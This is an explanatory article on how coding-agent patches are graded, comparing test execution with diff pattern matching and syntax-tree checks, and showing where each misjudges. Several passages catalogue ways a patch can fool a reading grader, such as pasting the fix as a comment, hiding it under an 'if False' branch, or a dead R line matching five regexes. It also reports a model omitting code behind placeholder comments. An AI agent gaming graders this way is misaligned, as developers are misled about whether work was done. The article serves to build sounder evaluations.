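# Grading code patches by pattern matching on the diff: how it works and when it misjudges

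## Patches, diffs, tests and graders

Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit the files in a software project and run commands to complete a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent submits a patch, which is the set of changes it made to the code repository. Developers who train an agent, or compare several on a benchmark, have thousands of patches to evaluate, so they use a grader, a program or another model that decides whether each patch does its job. Some graders apply the patch and run the resulting program. Others only read the patch and check it for expected text, a certain code structure or similarity to a known correct fix.

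### The anatomy of a diff

Agents usually hand in a patch as a diff, a text that lists the lines removed and added together with some unchanged lines around them. Here is a diff for an imaginary web shop whose cart ignored quantities, so that two mugs cost as much as one:

```diff
--- a/shop/cart.py
+++ b/shop/cart.py
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
 def total(items, discount=0):
     subtotal = 0
     for item in items:
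-        subtotal += item.price
+        subtotal += item.price * item.quantity
     if discount:
         subtotal -= subtotal * discount
     return subtotal
```

The first two lines are the file header. The line with three minus signs identifies the old version of the file, and the line with three plus signs identifies the new one. The line with the @@ signs opens a hunk, a stretch of the file where the two versions differ. Its numbers give the starting line and the line count for each version, here seven lines starting at line 12 in both. Each line below it starts with a minus if it exists only in the old version, a plus if it exists only in the new one, or a space if it is in both. The format has no sign for an altered line, so even a one-word edit appears as a removal followed by an addition.

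The lines that begin with a space are context lines. By default, diff prints three of them on each side of a change, according to the *Unified Format* page of its GNU manual. The companion program, patch, searches the file for these lines to find where a change belongs, so it can often place a hunk correctly even if the file's lines have shifted a little since someone made the diff.

A patch to several files has a header and one or more hunks for each file. Even then, a diff shows very little of a project. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, the reference patches (the fixes that the projects' own developers merged) changed an average of 32.8 lines, in codebases that averaged 438,000 lines (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The cart diff doesn't show whether an item has a `quantity` at all, or whether another file already multiplies by it. A grader can't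 determine either from the diff alone, so some reading graders also open the changed files or the whole repository.

### Grading by running tests

SWE-bench is also the usual model for execution-based grading, in which the grader applies the patch and runs tests on the program. Its 2,294 tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 12 Python projects. Each pull request resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Jimenez and colleagues split each diff into a test patch, containing changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, containing everything else. They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch and noted which ones changed status.

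Two groups of tests matter for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and check behaviour that the agent's patch should not change. For the web shop, a test that puts two 5-euro mugs in the cart and expects a total of 10 euros would be fail-to-pass, because the old code returns 5. A test that expects one mug with a 10 percent discount to cost 4.50 euros would be pass-to-pass.

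To grade an agent's patch, the SWE-bench program goes through these steps:

1. It resets the repository to the state before the fix.
2. It activates an environment prepared for that release of the project and installs the project in it.
3. It applies the test patch, then the agent's patch. If the agent's patch does not fit, the program strips surplus context lines, recalculates the numbers in the hunk header and tries once more.
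4. It runs the tests and reads each test's status from the log.

The patch counts as a solution only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed, and there is no partial credit, so a patch that passes 59 of 60 tests scores zero. The agent sees the issue text and the codebase but not the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks screened by human developers. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure. It captures the agent's changes with Git's diff command, applies them to the original repository and requires every test in both groups to pass.

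Such tests can be incomplete or too strict, but they do observe what the patched program does.

### Tests that only read

A reading grader never starts the program, and the vocabulary of testing makes this easy to miss. Consider the following test for the cart:

```python
class TestCart(unittest.TestCase):
    def test_total_uses_quantity(self):
        source = open("shop/cart.py").read()
        self.assertIn("item.price * item.quantity", source)
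```

Python's standard test runner treats this like any other test. If six such tests pass, the runner prints "Ran 6 tests" and "OK", and a results table will show that 6 of 6 tests passed. But the test only reads `cart.py` as text and never runs the patched program. An agent passes if it leaves the faulty sum alone and adds the comment `# item.price * item.quantity`, but fails if it corrects the sum by writing `item.quantity * item.price`.

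Some benchmarks have used suites like this. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) openly grades with unit tests that only parse source files, which suits tasks about code structure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took over tasks and their tests from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible public vulnerabilities. The project's five security experts judged those tests unfit as graders, because many inspected source text and a solution could sometimes pass the security tests by adding particular comments. The experts rewrote the tests for every vulnerability they had selected, so that each security test now attacks the running program and checks the result. They also added a control to confirm that the vulnerable code still fails when the fix's lines are pasted in as comments.

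A model can write a test report without running the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a model that acts as a "virtual test runner". It receives the patch and the test code, writes a structured report predicting how the tests would have gone, and then gives a verdict.

A reader can find out what a suite measures by opening a few of its tests and checking whether they call the patched code or only load its file. Some suites do both. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for task writers, gives the example of a task about Linux file permissions. One set of tests checked whether the right users could perform the right operations, while another checked the permission settings directly. Slightly different settings might still achieve the goal, but only the first set would accept them.

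### The kinds of reading grader

The simplest kind is a text pattern, where the grader searches the diff or the changed file for a fixed string or a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a set of strings. A syntax-tree check first parses the code into a structure that leaves out comments and layout, then looks there for a function, call or argument. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses rules over syntax trees to check that unwanted code patterns have been removed and wanted ones added, and also runs the project's tests. Security rules describe code that experts consider dangerous, and a scanner applies a collection of them to the changed files. A resemblance score measures how close the patch is to the reference patch. *SWE-RL* (2025) scores the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1 and uses that score as the reward in training. In language-model review,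 a model reads the patch and judges it. The models in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), for instance, decide whether an agent's patch is equivalent to the reference patch without running either.

Published descriptions do not always classify graders by whether they run the code. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* groups string matching, static analysis and fail-to-pass tests as "code-based graders" and contrasts them with graders that use a model. Classifying graders by what does the grading is sensible, but a score from a "code-based grader" may or may not depend on running the program. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) does separate execution-based from execution-free grading.

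### Why people grade without running the program

The main reason is that a test needs a working installation of the project, with the right language version and compatible versions of its dependencies. Jimenez and colleagues worked these out by hand for each release, using the projects' own documentation. They then validated 11,407 candidate tasks by execution and kept 2,294, though some of the others were dropped because no test changed from fail to pass, not because the installation broke.

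Benchmark builders commonly store each finished environment as a Docker image, a snapshot of a file system with all the software in place. SWE-Gym, a set of about 2,400 training tasks with one image per task, takes up about 6 terabytes, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). Song and colleagues had to spread roughly 13,000 images over several machines. Storage is the easier problem, since tasks from the same project can share an image. SWE-smith fits 50,000 tasks into about 295 gigabytes that way. Getting a project to install and run is harder to automate. When Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, set models to build environments for 40 repositories in nine languages, the best succeeded in 37.7% of cases. Today's stronger models probably do better. A badly built environment also makes tests fail whatever the patch contains, a problem OpenAI found in the original SWE-bench.

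Tests and pattern matching also differ in speed. Thillen and colleagues allow a project's test suite up to 15 minutes, while a text search over a diff takes a fraction of a second. The difference hardly matters for a hundred patches, but it adds up in training, where an agent may attempt each of several thousand tasks many times.

Graders that read the diff using fixed rules are also repeatable. The same pattern applied to the same diff gives the same verdict on every run and machine, whereas the result of an executed test may depend on timing or a network connection. Language-model review is not repeatable in this way, and Anthropic lists model-based graders as non-deterministic and more expensive than code-based ones. Repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a badly written pattern makes the same mistake every time.

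Some requirements concern the code itself rather than its behavior. For example, if the task is to replace every call to an outdated function with a newer one that behaves the same way, the tests pass before the agent has done anything. Reading the code is then the direct way to measure success, and running it can only confirm that the change broke nothing.

### False passes and false fails

Whatever its method, a grader that gives a plain verdict on a patch can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

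| | Grader passes the patch | Grader fails the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch does what the task requires | Correct pass | False fail |
| Patch does not do what the task requires | False pass | Correct fail |

In the web shop, the patch that only adds a comment is a false pass, and the patch with the two factors in the other order is a false fail. The rows of the table show whether a patch accomplishes the task, regardless of any other grader's verdict. In practice, researchers often treat test results as the truth when they measure a reading grader, so any errors in the tests carry over into the measurement.

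The two errors need separate rates, the share of wrong patches that pass and the share of correct patches that fail, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. If 90 of 100 patches are wrong, a grader that fails everything is 90% accurate but rejects all 10 correct patches. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for agent tasks, including some coding tasks, and ran those graders on solutions known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the graders rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. In the records the team analysed in detail, at least 87.9% of the wrongful rejections came from graders that had failed every solution to their task. Some graders for coding tasks required particular patch contents or a repair in a particular place, so they rejected valid fixes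 before checking any behaviour.

Both rates concern whether a pass means that the task was done. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this outcome validity and requires it in both directions, so that success should bring a pass and a pass should imply success. Outcome validity depends on the task as much as on the grader. In the cart test, a pass from the text search establishes that a certain string occurs in a certain file. That would be enough if the task were to put the string there, but the task was to charge customers for two mugs, and the string is evidence of that without proving it.

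## Writing a text pattern for a diff, and how it goes wrong

A text pattern takes a few minutes to write. Its author will probably test it on the reference patch, which should pass, and on an empty diff, which should fail. A pattern can get both right and still misjudge most other patches, as the following constructed example shows.

### A timeout for a web request

Suppose a small weather program contains the file `weather/client.py`:

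```python
import requests

API = "https://api.example.com"

def ping():
    return requests.get(API, timeout=2).ok

def fetch(city):
    url = f"{API}/weather/{city}"
    response = requests.get(url)
    response.raise_for_status()
    return response.json()
```

The `requests` library waits for a server indefinitely unless the caller sets a timeout. `ping` sets one and `fetch` does not, so `fetch` hangs whenever the weather server stops answering. The task is to give that request a 10-second timeout. The reference patch changes one line:

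```diff
--- a/weather/client.py
+++ b/weather/client.py
@@ -7,6 +7,6 @@
 
 def fetch(city):
     url = f"{API}/weather/{city}"
-    response = requests.get(url)
+    response = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
     response.raise_for_status()
     return response.json()
```

The grader searches the whole diff for `requests.get(` with `timeout=` somewhere after it on the same line:

```python
import re

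def grade(diff):
    return re.search(r"requests\.get\(.*timeout=", diff) is not None
```

In this regular expression, the backslashes make Python treat the dot and the bracket as ordinary characters. The `.*` matches any run of characters except line breaks, so both parts have to be on one line. The table shows the pattern's result for each of ten candidate patches.

| | Candidate patch | Pattern | What the patched program does | Result |
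|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The reference patch | Pass | `fetch` gives up after 10 seconds of silence | Correct pass |
| b | Adds the comment `# requests.get(url, timeout=10)` above the old call | Pass | `fetch` still hangs | False pass |
| c | Puts the new call under `if False:` and keeps the old call below it | Pass | `fetch` still hangs | False pass |
| d | Writes `timeout=None` | Pass | `fetch` still hangs, because `None` means no limit | False pass |
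| e | Removes `timeout=2` from `ping` | Pass | `fetch` still hangs, and now `ping` can hang too | False pass |
| f | Adds a docstring to `fetch` | Pass | `fetch` still hangs | False pass |
| g | Adds a call with a timeout to `tests/test_client.py` only | Pass | `fetch` still hangs | False pass |
| h | Sets a 10-second default in a new file and makes `fetch` use it | Fail | `fetch` gives up after 10 seconds of silence | False fail |
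| i | Writes the correct call over four lines | Fail | `fetch` gives up after 10 seconds of silence | False fail |
| j | Writes the correct line but leaves a bracket open on the next one | Pass | Python reports a syntax error and cannot load the file | False pass |

All seven wrong patches pass, and two of the three correct ones fail. I chose these patches to break the pattern, so the tally is not an estimate of how often the pattern would misjudge real submissions.

 

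The docstring patch (f) passes because of an unchanged line. Its diff contains three context lines above the new text, and one of them belongs to `ping`:

```diff
@@ -6,6 +6,7 @@
     return requests.get(API, timeout=2).ok
 
 def fetch(city):
+    """Return the current weather for a city."""
     url = f"{API}/weather/{city}"
     response = requests.get(url)
     response.raise_for_status()
```

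The patch with the default (h) creates a file `weather/net.py` with the line `get = partial(requests.get, timeout=10)`. Python's `partial` builds a new function with some arguments already filled in, and `fetch` now calls that function. The patch behaves identically to the reference patch, but `requests.get` has a comma after it instead of a bracket, so the pattern doesn't match.

### Repairing the pattern

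Several of these errors arise because the grader searches text that has no bearing on the task. Three filters remove most of that text.

**Added lines only.** The grader keeps the lines that start with a plus sign, except the `+++` header. *PAGENT* (2025), a tool that looks for type and structure errors in other agents' patches, extracts added lines the same way. This filter eliminates the match on a removed line (e) and the match on a context line (f), leaving seven wrong verdicts.

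The rule has a small flaw and a larger one. In C, a line at the left margin that reads `++count;` appears in a diff as `+++count;`, so a careless filter takes it for a header. A parser that counts lines using the numbers in the hunk header avoids this. The larger flaw concerns code that was already spread over several lines. If `fetch` had originally contained

```python
    response = requests.get(
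        url,
    )
```

then a correct patch could add the single line `timeout=10,` and nothing else. The text `requests.get(` would be on a context line, the filter would discard it, and the patch would fail.

**The grader now keeps only changes to `weather/client.py`.** The patch that edits only a test file (g) therefore fails, and six wrong verdicts remain. This filter also removes changes that the agent did not make. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, reports that about 200 of 220 diffs submitted for tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx contained byte-identical changes to `setup.py` or `tox.ini` that came with the agent's container. The previous filter would have kept these changes because they are added lines, and a pattern that matched one of the pinned dependencies in them would have given the agent credit for an edit it did not make.

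The file filter looks for the fix only in the file where the reference patch put it, so an agent that moves `fetch` to a new file and fixes it there will fail.

To strip comments, the grader deletes everything from a `#` to the end of the line. Patch (b), which only adds a comment, now fails, leaving five wrong verdicts. This simple rule also causes errors when a `#` is inside a string. In `requests.get("https://example.com/#today", timeout=10)`, it deletes everything from the middle of the URL onward, including the timeout. Python's tokenizer can tell comments from strings, but a docstring is a string, so a patch that mentions the call in a docstring would still pass.

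With all three filters, the grader looks like this:

```python
def grade(diff):
    path = None
    for line in diff.splitlines():
        if line.startswith("+++ "):
            path = line[6:]                  # drop "+++ b/"
        elif line.startswith("+") and path == "weather/client.py":
            code = line[1:].split("#")[0]    # drop the sign and any comment
            if re.search(r"requests\.get\(.*timeout=", code):
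                return True
    return False
```

| Version of the grader | Verdicts newly corrected | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole diff | | 9 |
| Added lines only | Removed line (e), context line (f) | 7 |
| Right file only | Test file (g) | 6 |
| Comments stripped | Comment (b) | 5 |

These filters are worth having in any text-based grader because they take only a dozen lines of code and fix four of the nine errors without changing the pattern.

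### The errors that filtering leaves

Three wrong patches still pass: the call in a dead branch (c), the call with `timeout=None` (d) and the correct line beside a syntax error (j). Two correct patches still fail, those with the default in another file (h) and the split call (i). More filtering would not fix any of these five. For c, d, i and j, the grader already reads the lines that matter. For h, the file filter discards the line in `weather/net.py` that sets the timeout, but the pattern did not match that line even when the grader searched the whole diff.

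The syntax error is the easiest to deal with, since a compiler can find it without running the program. For Python, `python -m py_compile weather/client.py` is enough. *EviACT* (2026), a system that repairs programs, puts every candidate patch through a "compile gate" before it runs any tests. The gate multiplies three values, each either 0 or 1:

g(p) = I_diff(p) × I_apply(p) × I_comp(s₀ ⊕ p)

Here p is the patch and s₀ ⊕ p is the original code with the patch applied. The first value is 1 if the patch is a well-formed diff, the second if it applies cleanly, and the third if the result passes a syntax or build check. If any value is 0, the product is 0. Candidate j would fail the third check because of its unclosed bracket. This check needs to run on the whole patched code because added lines are often invalid on their own. For example, adding an `else:` branch to an existing `if` can produce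 valid Python even though the added lines alone would be a syntax error.

The obvious way to exclude `timeout=None` is to search for `timeout=10`. That pattern rejects candidate d and also a patch that defines `TIMEOUT = 10` at the top of the file and passes `timeout=TIMEOUT`, which many reviewers would prefer. It accepts `timeout=10 * 60`, a limit of ten minutes. Allowing any name after the equals sign would admit the constant, but it would also admit a constant whose value is 1,000 and, unless the author excludes it, `None`.

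The split call needs a pattern that can cross line breaks. Python has an option that lets the dot match them, and with it the pattern finds candidate i in the joined text of the added lines. Unfortunately it also finds `requests.get(url)` in one function and `subprocess.run(command, timeout=60)` forty lines further down. A more careful pattern stops at the first closing bracket:

```python
r"requests\.get\([^)]*timeout="
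```

This handles candidate i and ignores the distant `subprocess` call. But it fails `requests.get(build_url(city), timeout=10)`, because the first closing bracket belongs to `build_url`. Python's standard regular expressions cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, but a parser can, which is one reason to use syntax-tree checks instead.

The dead branch is harder to detect. A grader could search for `if False:`, but an agent can also make a line unreachable by putting a `return` above it, testing a setting that is never on, or placing it in a function that nothing calls. No program can determine for all code whether a given line will run, although a good analyser can settle many simple cases.

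That leaves the default in another file. The grader's author could add alternatives for `partial(requests.get, timeout=10)`, a wrapper function, a session object with its own default, and a different HTTP library. Each alternative makes the pattern longer, and the pattern still covers only the solutions the author thought of. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security weaknesses, found this problem in its own graders. It had panels of AI judges inspect patched repositories, reviewed the cases where the judges and the grader disagreed, and replaced checks that assumed the reference patch's structure with checks of behaviour.

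Candidate h is a false fail only because of how the task is worded. "Give the request a 10-second timeout" allows a default in another file. If the instruction had been to pass the timeout as an argument to `requests.get` in `weather/client.py`, the same patch would have violated it, and the grader would have been right to reject the patch. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, uses the term "instruction–verifier mismatch" for a grader that rejects solutions the instruction permits, or that checks something the instruction does not specify. Its few checks on source code enforce rules stated in the instruction, such as which programming language to use or the removal of an old interface. Rewriting one sentence of the task may be a better fix than adding another alternative to the pattern, provided a user would really want the new requirement.

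A pattern written as a quick check can become hard to maintain. In *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, Kawazoe describes a check that extracted file names from a work ticket and failed an agent's patch if the diff did not touch all of them. About half the tickets named no files, so the check skipped them. Others mentioned a file only as background reading, and the check failed agents that had correctly left it alone. Kawazoe excluded sections with headings such as "References" and "Notes", but colleagues then wrote tickets with sections called "Background" and "Context". After half a year he deleted the check in a change that removed 742 lines. This is one developer's account of his own product, and his account of the false alarms is more convincing than his conclusion that running the tests catches everything the check did. In the incident that led him to write the check, the automated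 tests had passed even though the implementation was missing from the patch.

### One edit, several diffs

The same patch can have several valid diffs, although the example so far has assumed only one. A diff is a program's description of how two versions of a file differ, and a text pattern may match one valid description but not another.

The simplest source of variation is the number of context lines. With Git's usual three, the split call (i) and the default in another file (h) both fail the original, unfiltered pattern. With four, the hunk around the changed call starts one line earlier and includes `return requests.get(API, timeout=2).ok` from `ping`, so both patches pass. These verdicts happen to be right, but any wrong patch that changes the same line of `fetch` would pass too. With two context lines, the docstring patch (f) would correctly fail. The filter for added lines removes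 this variation.

It does not remove the effect of whitespace. Imagine an eleventh patch, which makes `ping` return `False` on a network error and never touches `fetch`:

```diff
 def ping():
-    return requests.get(API, timeout=2).ok
+    try:
+        return requests.get(API, timeout=2).ok
+    except requests.RequestException:
+        return False
```

The old line is now indented four more spaces, so the diff lists it as removed and added. The added copy is in the right file and outside any comment, so the repaired grader passes the patch. If the diff is made with Git's `-w` option, which ignores whitespace, the line becomes context and the patch fails, as it should. A diff made this way can be searched but may not apply correctly, so a grader that also runs tests needs a second, ordinary diff.

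Renames have a similar effect. If an agent renames `client.py` without changing its contents, Git can show only the old and new names. With rename detection off, the diff shows the whole old file as removed and the whole new file as added, so every line of `ping` appears as an added line. The file filter would reject this patch because the path has changed, but it would also reject a correct fix in the renamed file for the same reason.

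The remaining choice is the algorithm that pairs up the lines of the two versions. Git offers four. Its default, Myers, looks for a small number of changes and may pair up any identical lines, including blank lines and lone brackets. Histogram looks for lines that occur rarely, such as the heading of a function, and aligns the rest of the file around them. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, give an example from a Java project for biological microscopy. A developer inserted a check for a missing path above this line, which stayed as it was:

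```java
java.net.URL imgURL = GuiImporter.class.getResource(path);
```

The Histogram diff algorithm shows the line containing `getResource(path)` as unchanged context. Myers, Git's default, matches some brackets differently and shows the same line as removed in one place and added in another. A grader that searches added lines for `getResource(path)` would therefore pass the patch under Git's default settings and fail it under Histogram.

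Nugroho and colleagues ran both algorithms on the history of 14 open-source Java projects to see how often the choice matters. Depending on the project, the number of added or removed lines differed in at least one file in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits (recorded sets of changes), and the position of the changed lines differed in 2.8% to 13.9%. The second range is an upper limit on how often the choice could change a grader's verdict, because the added lines are the same when the positions agree, and a difference affects the verdict only if it falls on a line that matters to the pattern. The team told Git to ignore whitespace and blank lines, so the figures reflect only the choice of algorithm. They also come from commits by human developers, and agents' patches may differ.

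Neither algorithm always gives the better diff. When the researchers compared the two outputs by hand, they judged Histogram's better in 62.6% of files with code changes and Myers's better in 16.9%. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) reports, however, that when all four algorithms were run on every commit in Git's own repository, Myers produced the smallest possible diff slightly more often than Histogram did.

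A grader should therefore not search the diff the agent submits. It can instead apply the patch to a clean copy of the repository and make its own diff, with a fixed algorithm, context size and treatment of renames and whitespace, so that identical edits at least get the same verdict. Searching the patched file instead of a diff also avoids the problem, but it matches code that was there before the patch, which the added-lines filter prevented. In the weather program, `ping` already contains a match, so an empty patch would pass.

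### Five patterns and one line of dead code

A published benchmark contained a check with the same weakness that the dead branch exposed in the timeout example. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks from professional work in 55 fields. Each task has an `evaluate()` function that scores the agent's output from 0 to 1. The team preferred fixed rules to language-model judges wherever possible, and reviewers sent back any task whose only proposed scoring method was to ask a model whether the result looked right.

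One task calls for a survival analysis, a statistical study of how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The agent writes a script in R, a language for statistics. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, examined the evaluator during an audit of the benchmark and found that it checks the script by applying five regular expressions to the source text. It never runs the script. A single line of dead code satisfies all five expressions. A constructed line of that kind might be:

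```r
if (FALSE) { library(survival); survfit(Surv(time, event) ~ arm); coxph(Surv(time, event) ~ age); ggsave("curve.png") }
```

R never runs the code inside the braces, but the line contains the survival package's name and calls to four functions that a real analysis might use. Zhang and colleagues report that the evaluator passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

Requiring five patterns to match is no safer here than requiring one, because an agent that pastes in a line of code, or leaves an abandoned attempt in the script, matches all five at once. Requiring several matches would help if they were independent, so that an agent that got one by accident was unlikely to get the others. An agent can also pass without intending to cheat. Its script can load the right package and call the right functions on the wrong column of the data, and the source text will still look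 correct.

The evaluator used fixed rules rather than a model's opinion, as the benchmark prefers, but those rules check the script's wording, while the task asks for survival times. A source check could still have been useful as a first step. The benchmark's most common scoring scheme first checks a basic condition, such as whether the output file parses, and gives a score of 0 if it fails. Otherwise, the evaluator measures the output's quality. The tasks also come with reference results that the agent cannot see. Comparing the submitted survival times with these results, within a reasonable tolerance, would have exposed the random numbers whatever the script looked like.

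## Checking the structure of the changed code

A syntax tree records what a text pattern misses, namely where each call ends and which function it belongs to. Every function, call and argument is a node attached to whatever contains it. Python includes a parser in its `ast` module. For the corrected line in the weather program, the part of the tree that matters looks roughly like this:

```
Call
    function:   requests.get
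    arguments:  url
    keywords:   timeout = 10
```

The call split over four lines (i) has the same tree as it would on one line, because the tree omits layout and comments. Docstrings are included as strings, so a search for call nodes doesn't match them.

### The ten timeout patches again

The next grader reads the whole of `weather/client.py` after the patch, finds the function `fetch`, and looks inside it for a call to `requests.get` with a `timeout` argument:

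```python
import ast

def grade(source):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(source)
    except SyntaxError:
        return False
    for func in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(func, ast.FunctionDef) and func.name == "fetch":
            for node in ast.walk(func):
                if (isinstance(node, ast.Call)
                        and ast.unparse(node.func) == "requests.get"
                        and any(k.arg == "timeout" for k in node.keywords)):
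                    return True
    return False
```

The filtered text pattern made five errors on the ten patches, and this rule corrects two of them. The split call (i) now passes, and the patch with the unclosed bracket (j) fails because the file does not parse. The rule also handles inputs that caused problems for the text version, such as a `#` inside a web address, a nested call like `build_url(city)`, and a fix that only adds the line `timeout=10,` to an existing call. The rule specifies which function to check, so the timeout that `ping` already had no longer affects the result. The choice of diff algorithm doesn't affect it either, because the grader never uses a diff.

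Three verdicts are still wrong. The patch with the call under `if False:` (c) passes because the call is still a call node inside `fetch`, and the patch with `timeout=None` (d) passes because it has a `timeout` argument. The patch that sets the default in `weather/net.py` (h) is correct but fails because `fetch` no longer contains a call to `requests.get`. A correct patch that begins with `from requests import get` would also fail, unless the grader resolves imported names.

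A rule that forbids bad code makes different mistakes from one that requires good code. Suppose the grader instead rejects the file if `fetch` contains a `requests.get` call with no timeout or with `timeout=None`, and passes any other file that parses. This rule judges all ten patches correctly. The dead-branch patch fails because the old call is still there below the branch, and the patch with the default elsewhere passes because it contains no forbidden call. But the ten patches were designed to break a different rule, so this result overstates the new rule's accuracy. The new rule would wrongly pass a patch that switches to `requests.request("GET", url)`, which sends the same request with no time limit, or one that deletes the request and returns an empty dictionary.

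Bandit, a security scanner for Python, has a ban of this kind. Its rule *B113* reports both a missing timeout and `timeout=None`. The rule is simple, but a user found that version 1.7.5 also wrongly reported `timeout=60 * 3`, a valid three-minute limit, which the syntax tree records as a multiplication instead of a number.

A patch could also put `LIMIT = None` at the top of the file and write `timeout=LIMIT` in the call. The call node then contains only a name, so a rule that checks for `None` there does not match. Dataflow rules handle this by tracing where a value came from. Thillen and colleagues use them in their CodeTaste benchmark and give the example of a JavaScript rule that matches `theme.colors` followed by any property. With tracing switched on, the rule also matches `themeColors.primary` if an earlier line has set `themeColors = theme.colors`. Their tracing stays within one file,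 so it could not connect `fetch` to the default in `weather/net.py`. Some analysers trace values across files, and one of those could probably settle candidate h.

### Why a rule about form cannot settle behaviour

Each refinement removes some errors, but no number of refinements would remove them all. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, states that no checker can correctly answer a question about a program's behavior for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

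A variation on `fetch` shows why:

```python
def fetch(city):
    other_program()
    return requests.get(f"{API}/weather/{city}", timeout=10).json()
```

This version reaches its request only if `other_program` finishes. A checker that could always tell whether `fetch` reaches the request could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker can do this.

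The grader above can check whether `fetch` contains a call with a timeout argument in any file. This is a check of the code's form, and by Rice's theorem no such check can judge behaviour correctly for every possible patch. It must pass some wrong patch or fail some correct one. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens in practice, so the error rate has to be measured. A rule may be right about every patch that agents actually submit, and its author can choose which way it errs, for instance by failing every patch whose timeout is not a plain number.

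### Counting nodes

Structural graders are common in benchmarks for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), because the project's tests usually pass before the agent starts.

An early example comes from the coding tool Aider. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a habit of leaving out code and writing a comment such as "…add logic here…" in its place. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 Python tasks designed to provoke and measure this. Each task asks the model to take a method out of a large class and make it a separate function with the same name. The grader then checks that:

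1. the file parses as valid Python;
2. a function with that name exists outside the class;
3. the function has about as many syntax-tree nodes as the method had;
4. the class still exists and has shrunk by about that many nodes.

The third check relies on comments having no nodes. If the model replaces half a method with a comment, half the method's nodes disappear.

The count does not change if the model turns a `True` into a `False` or swaps two arguments, so a patch with either mistake passes. The instruction also asks the model to update any calls to the old method, but none of the four checks covers those calls, so a patch can pass while still calling a method that no longer exists. The benchmark's author describes this as a basic sanity check and "not a rigorous test" of the refactoring.

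The score needs careful interpretation even as a measure of laziness. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with Aider's older format for submitting edits, so it failed about 71 of the 89 tasks, but it wrote lazy comments on only 12. Most of the failures must have had another cause, perhaps edits that did not apply properly, which the first check was there to catch. Switching to diffs raised the score to 61% and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments to four. The new format therefore helped with something besides laziness, but the pass rate alone is not enough to identify what.

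### Testing a refactoring part by part

Gautam and colleagues write a separate test for each part of a refactoring. RefactorBench has 100 tasks with between 2 and 27 syntax-tree tests each, 6.5 on average, and a patch has to pass all the tests for its task. Nothing runs the patched program, and the prompt includes an instruction not to run the project's own tests. The syntax-tree tests are fast (eight took 0.046 seconds in one published log), and the name of each failed test shows which part of the refactoring is missing.

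The team's published example of a test file is for Scrapy, a library for crawling websites. The task is to bundle the parameters of the function `gunzip`, which unpacks compressed data, into a new class called `GunzipParams`, and to make every use of the function create a `GunzipParams` object. There are nine tests. The following constructed code passes the three that concern the function's own file:

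```python
class GunzipParams:
    def __init__(self, data, max_size=0):
        self.data = data
        self.max_size = max_size

def gunzip(params: GunzipParams) -> bytes:
    return b""
```

This patch would make every compressed page come out empty. The tests check the function's parameter and declared return type, but nothing in its body.

The tests for the callers have a stranger flaw. They are supposed to establish that the code passes a `GunzipParams` object, but what they mainly check is whether the argument is a plain variable. For a file with a single call to `gunzip`, the results are as follows:

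| Code in the calling file | Correct for the new function? | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| `params = GunzipParams(body, limit)`, then `gunzip(params)` | Yes | Pass |
| `gunzip(GunzipParams(body, limit))` | Yes | Fail |
| `gunzip(body)` | No | Pass |
| `gunzip(body, max_size=limit)` | No | Pass |

The second row probably follows the instruction most directly. The last row is an old-style call, which passes because the test counts only arguments without a keyword.

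The tests also reject a `GunzipParams` class written as a dataclass, Python's shorthand for a class that mainly holds values. They check for assignments to `self.data` and `self.max_size`, and a dataclass normally contains neither. A function without type annotations also fails, although the instruction does not require them.

One test file cannot show how common such flaws are in the other 99 tasks. Gautam and colleagues also had a developer attempt all 100 tasks, with a five-minute limit on each, and the developer passed 87%. At most 13 attempts were therefore wrongly rejected. Agents may write in a different style from this developer, so their rate of wrongful rejection could be higher or lower.

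Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering LLMs* that GPT-5.2 passed 62% of RefactorBench but none of the tasks that call for a parameter object, the kind of change `gunzip` needs. They treat this as a weakness of the model. It may well be one, but the tests may also have rejected valid patches, since the `gunzip` test file rejects both a dataclass and a direct `GunzipParams(...)` argument. Someone would have to read the failed patches to find out which explanation is right.

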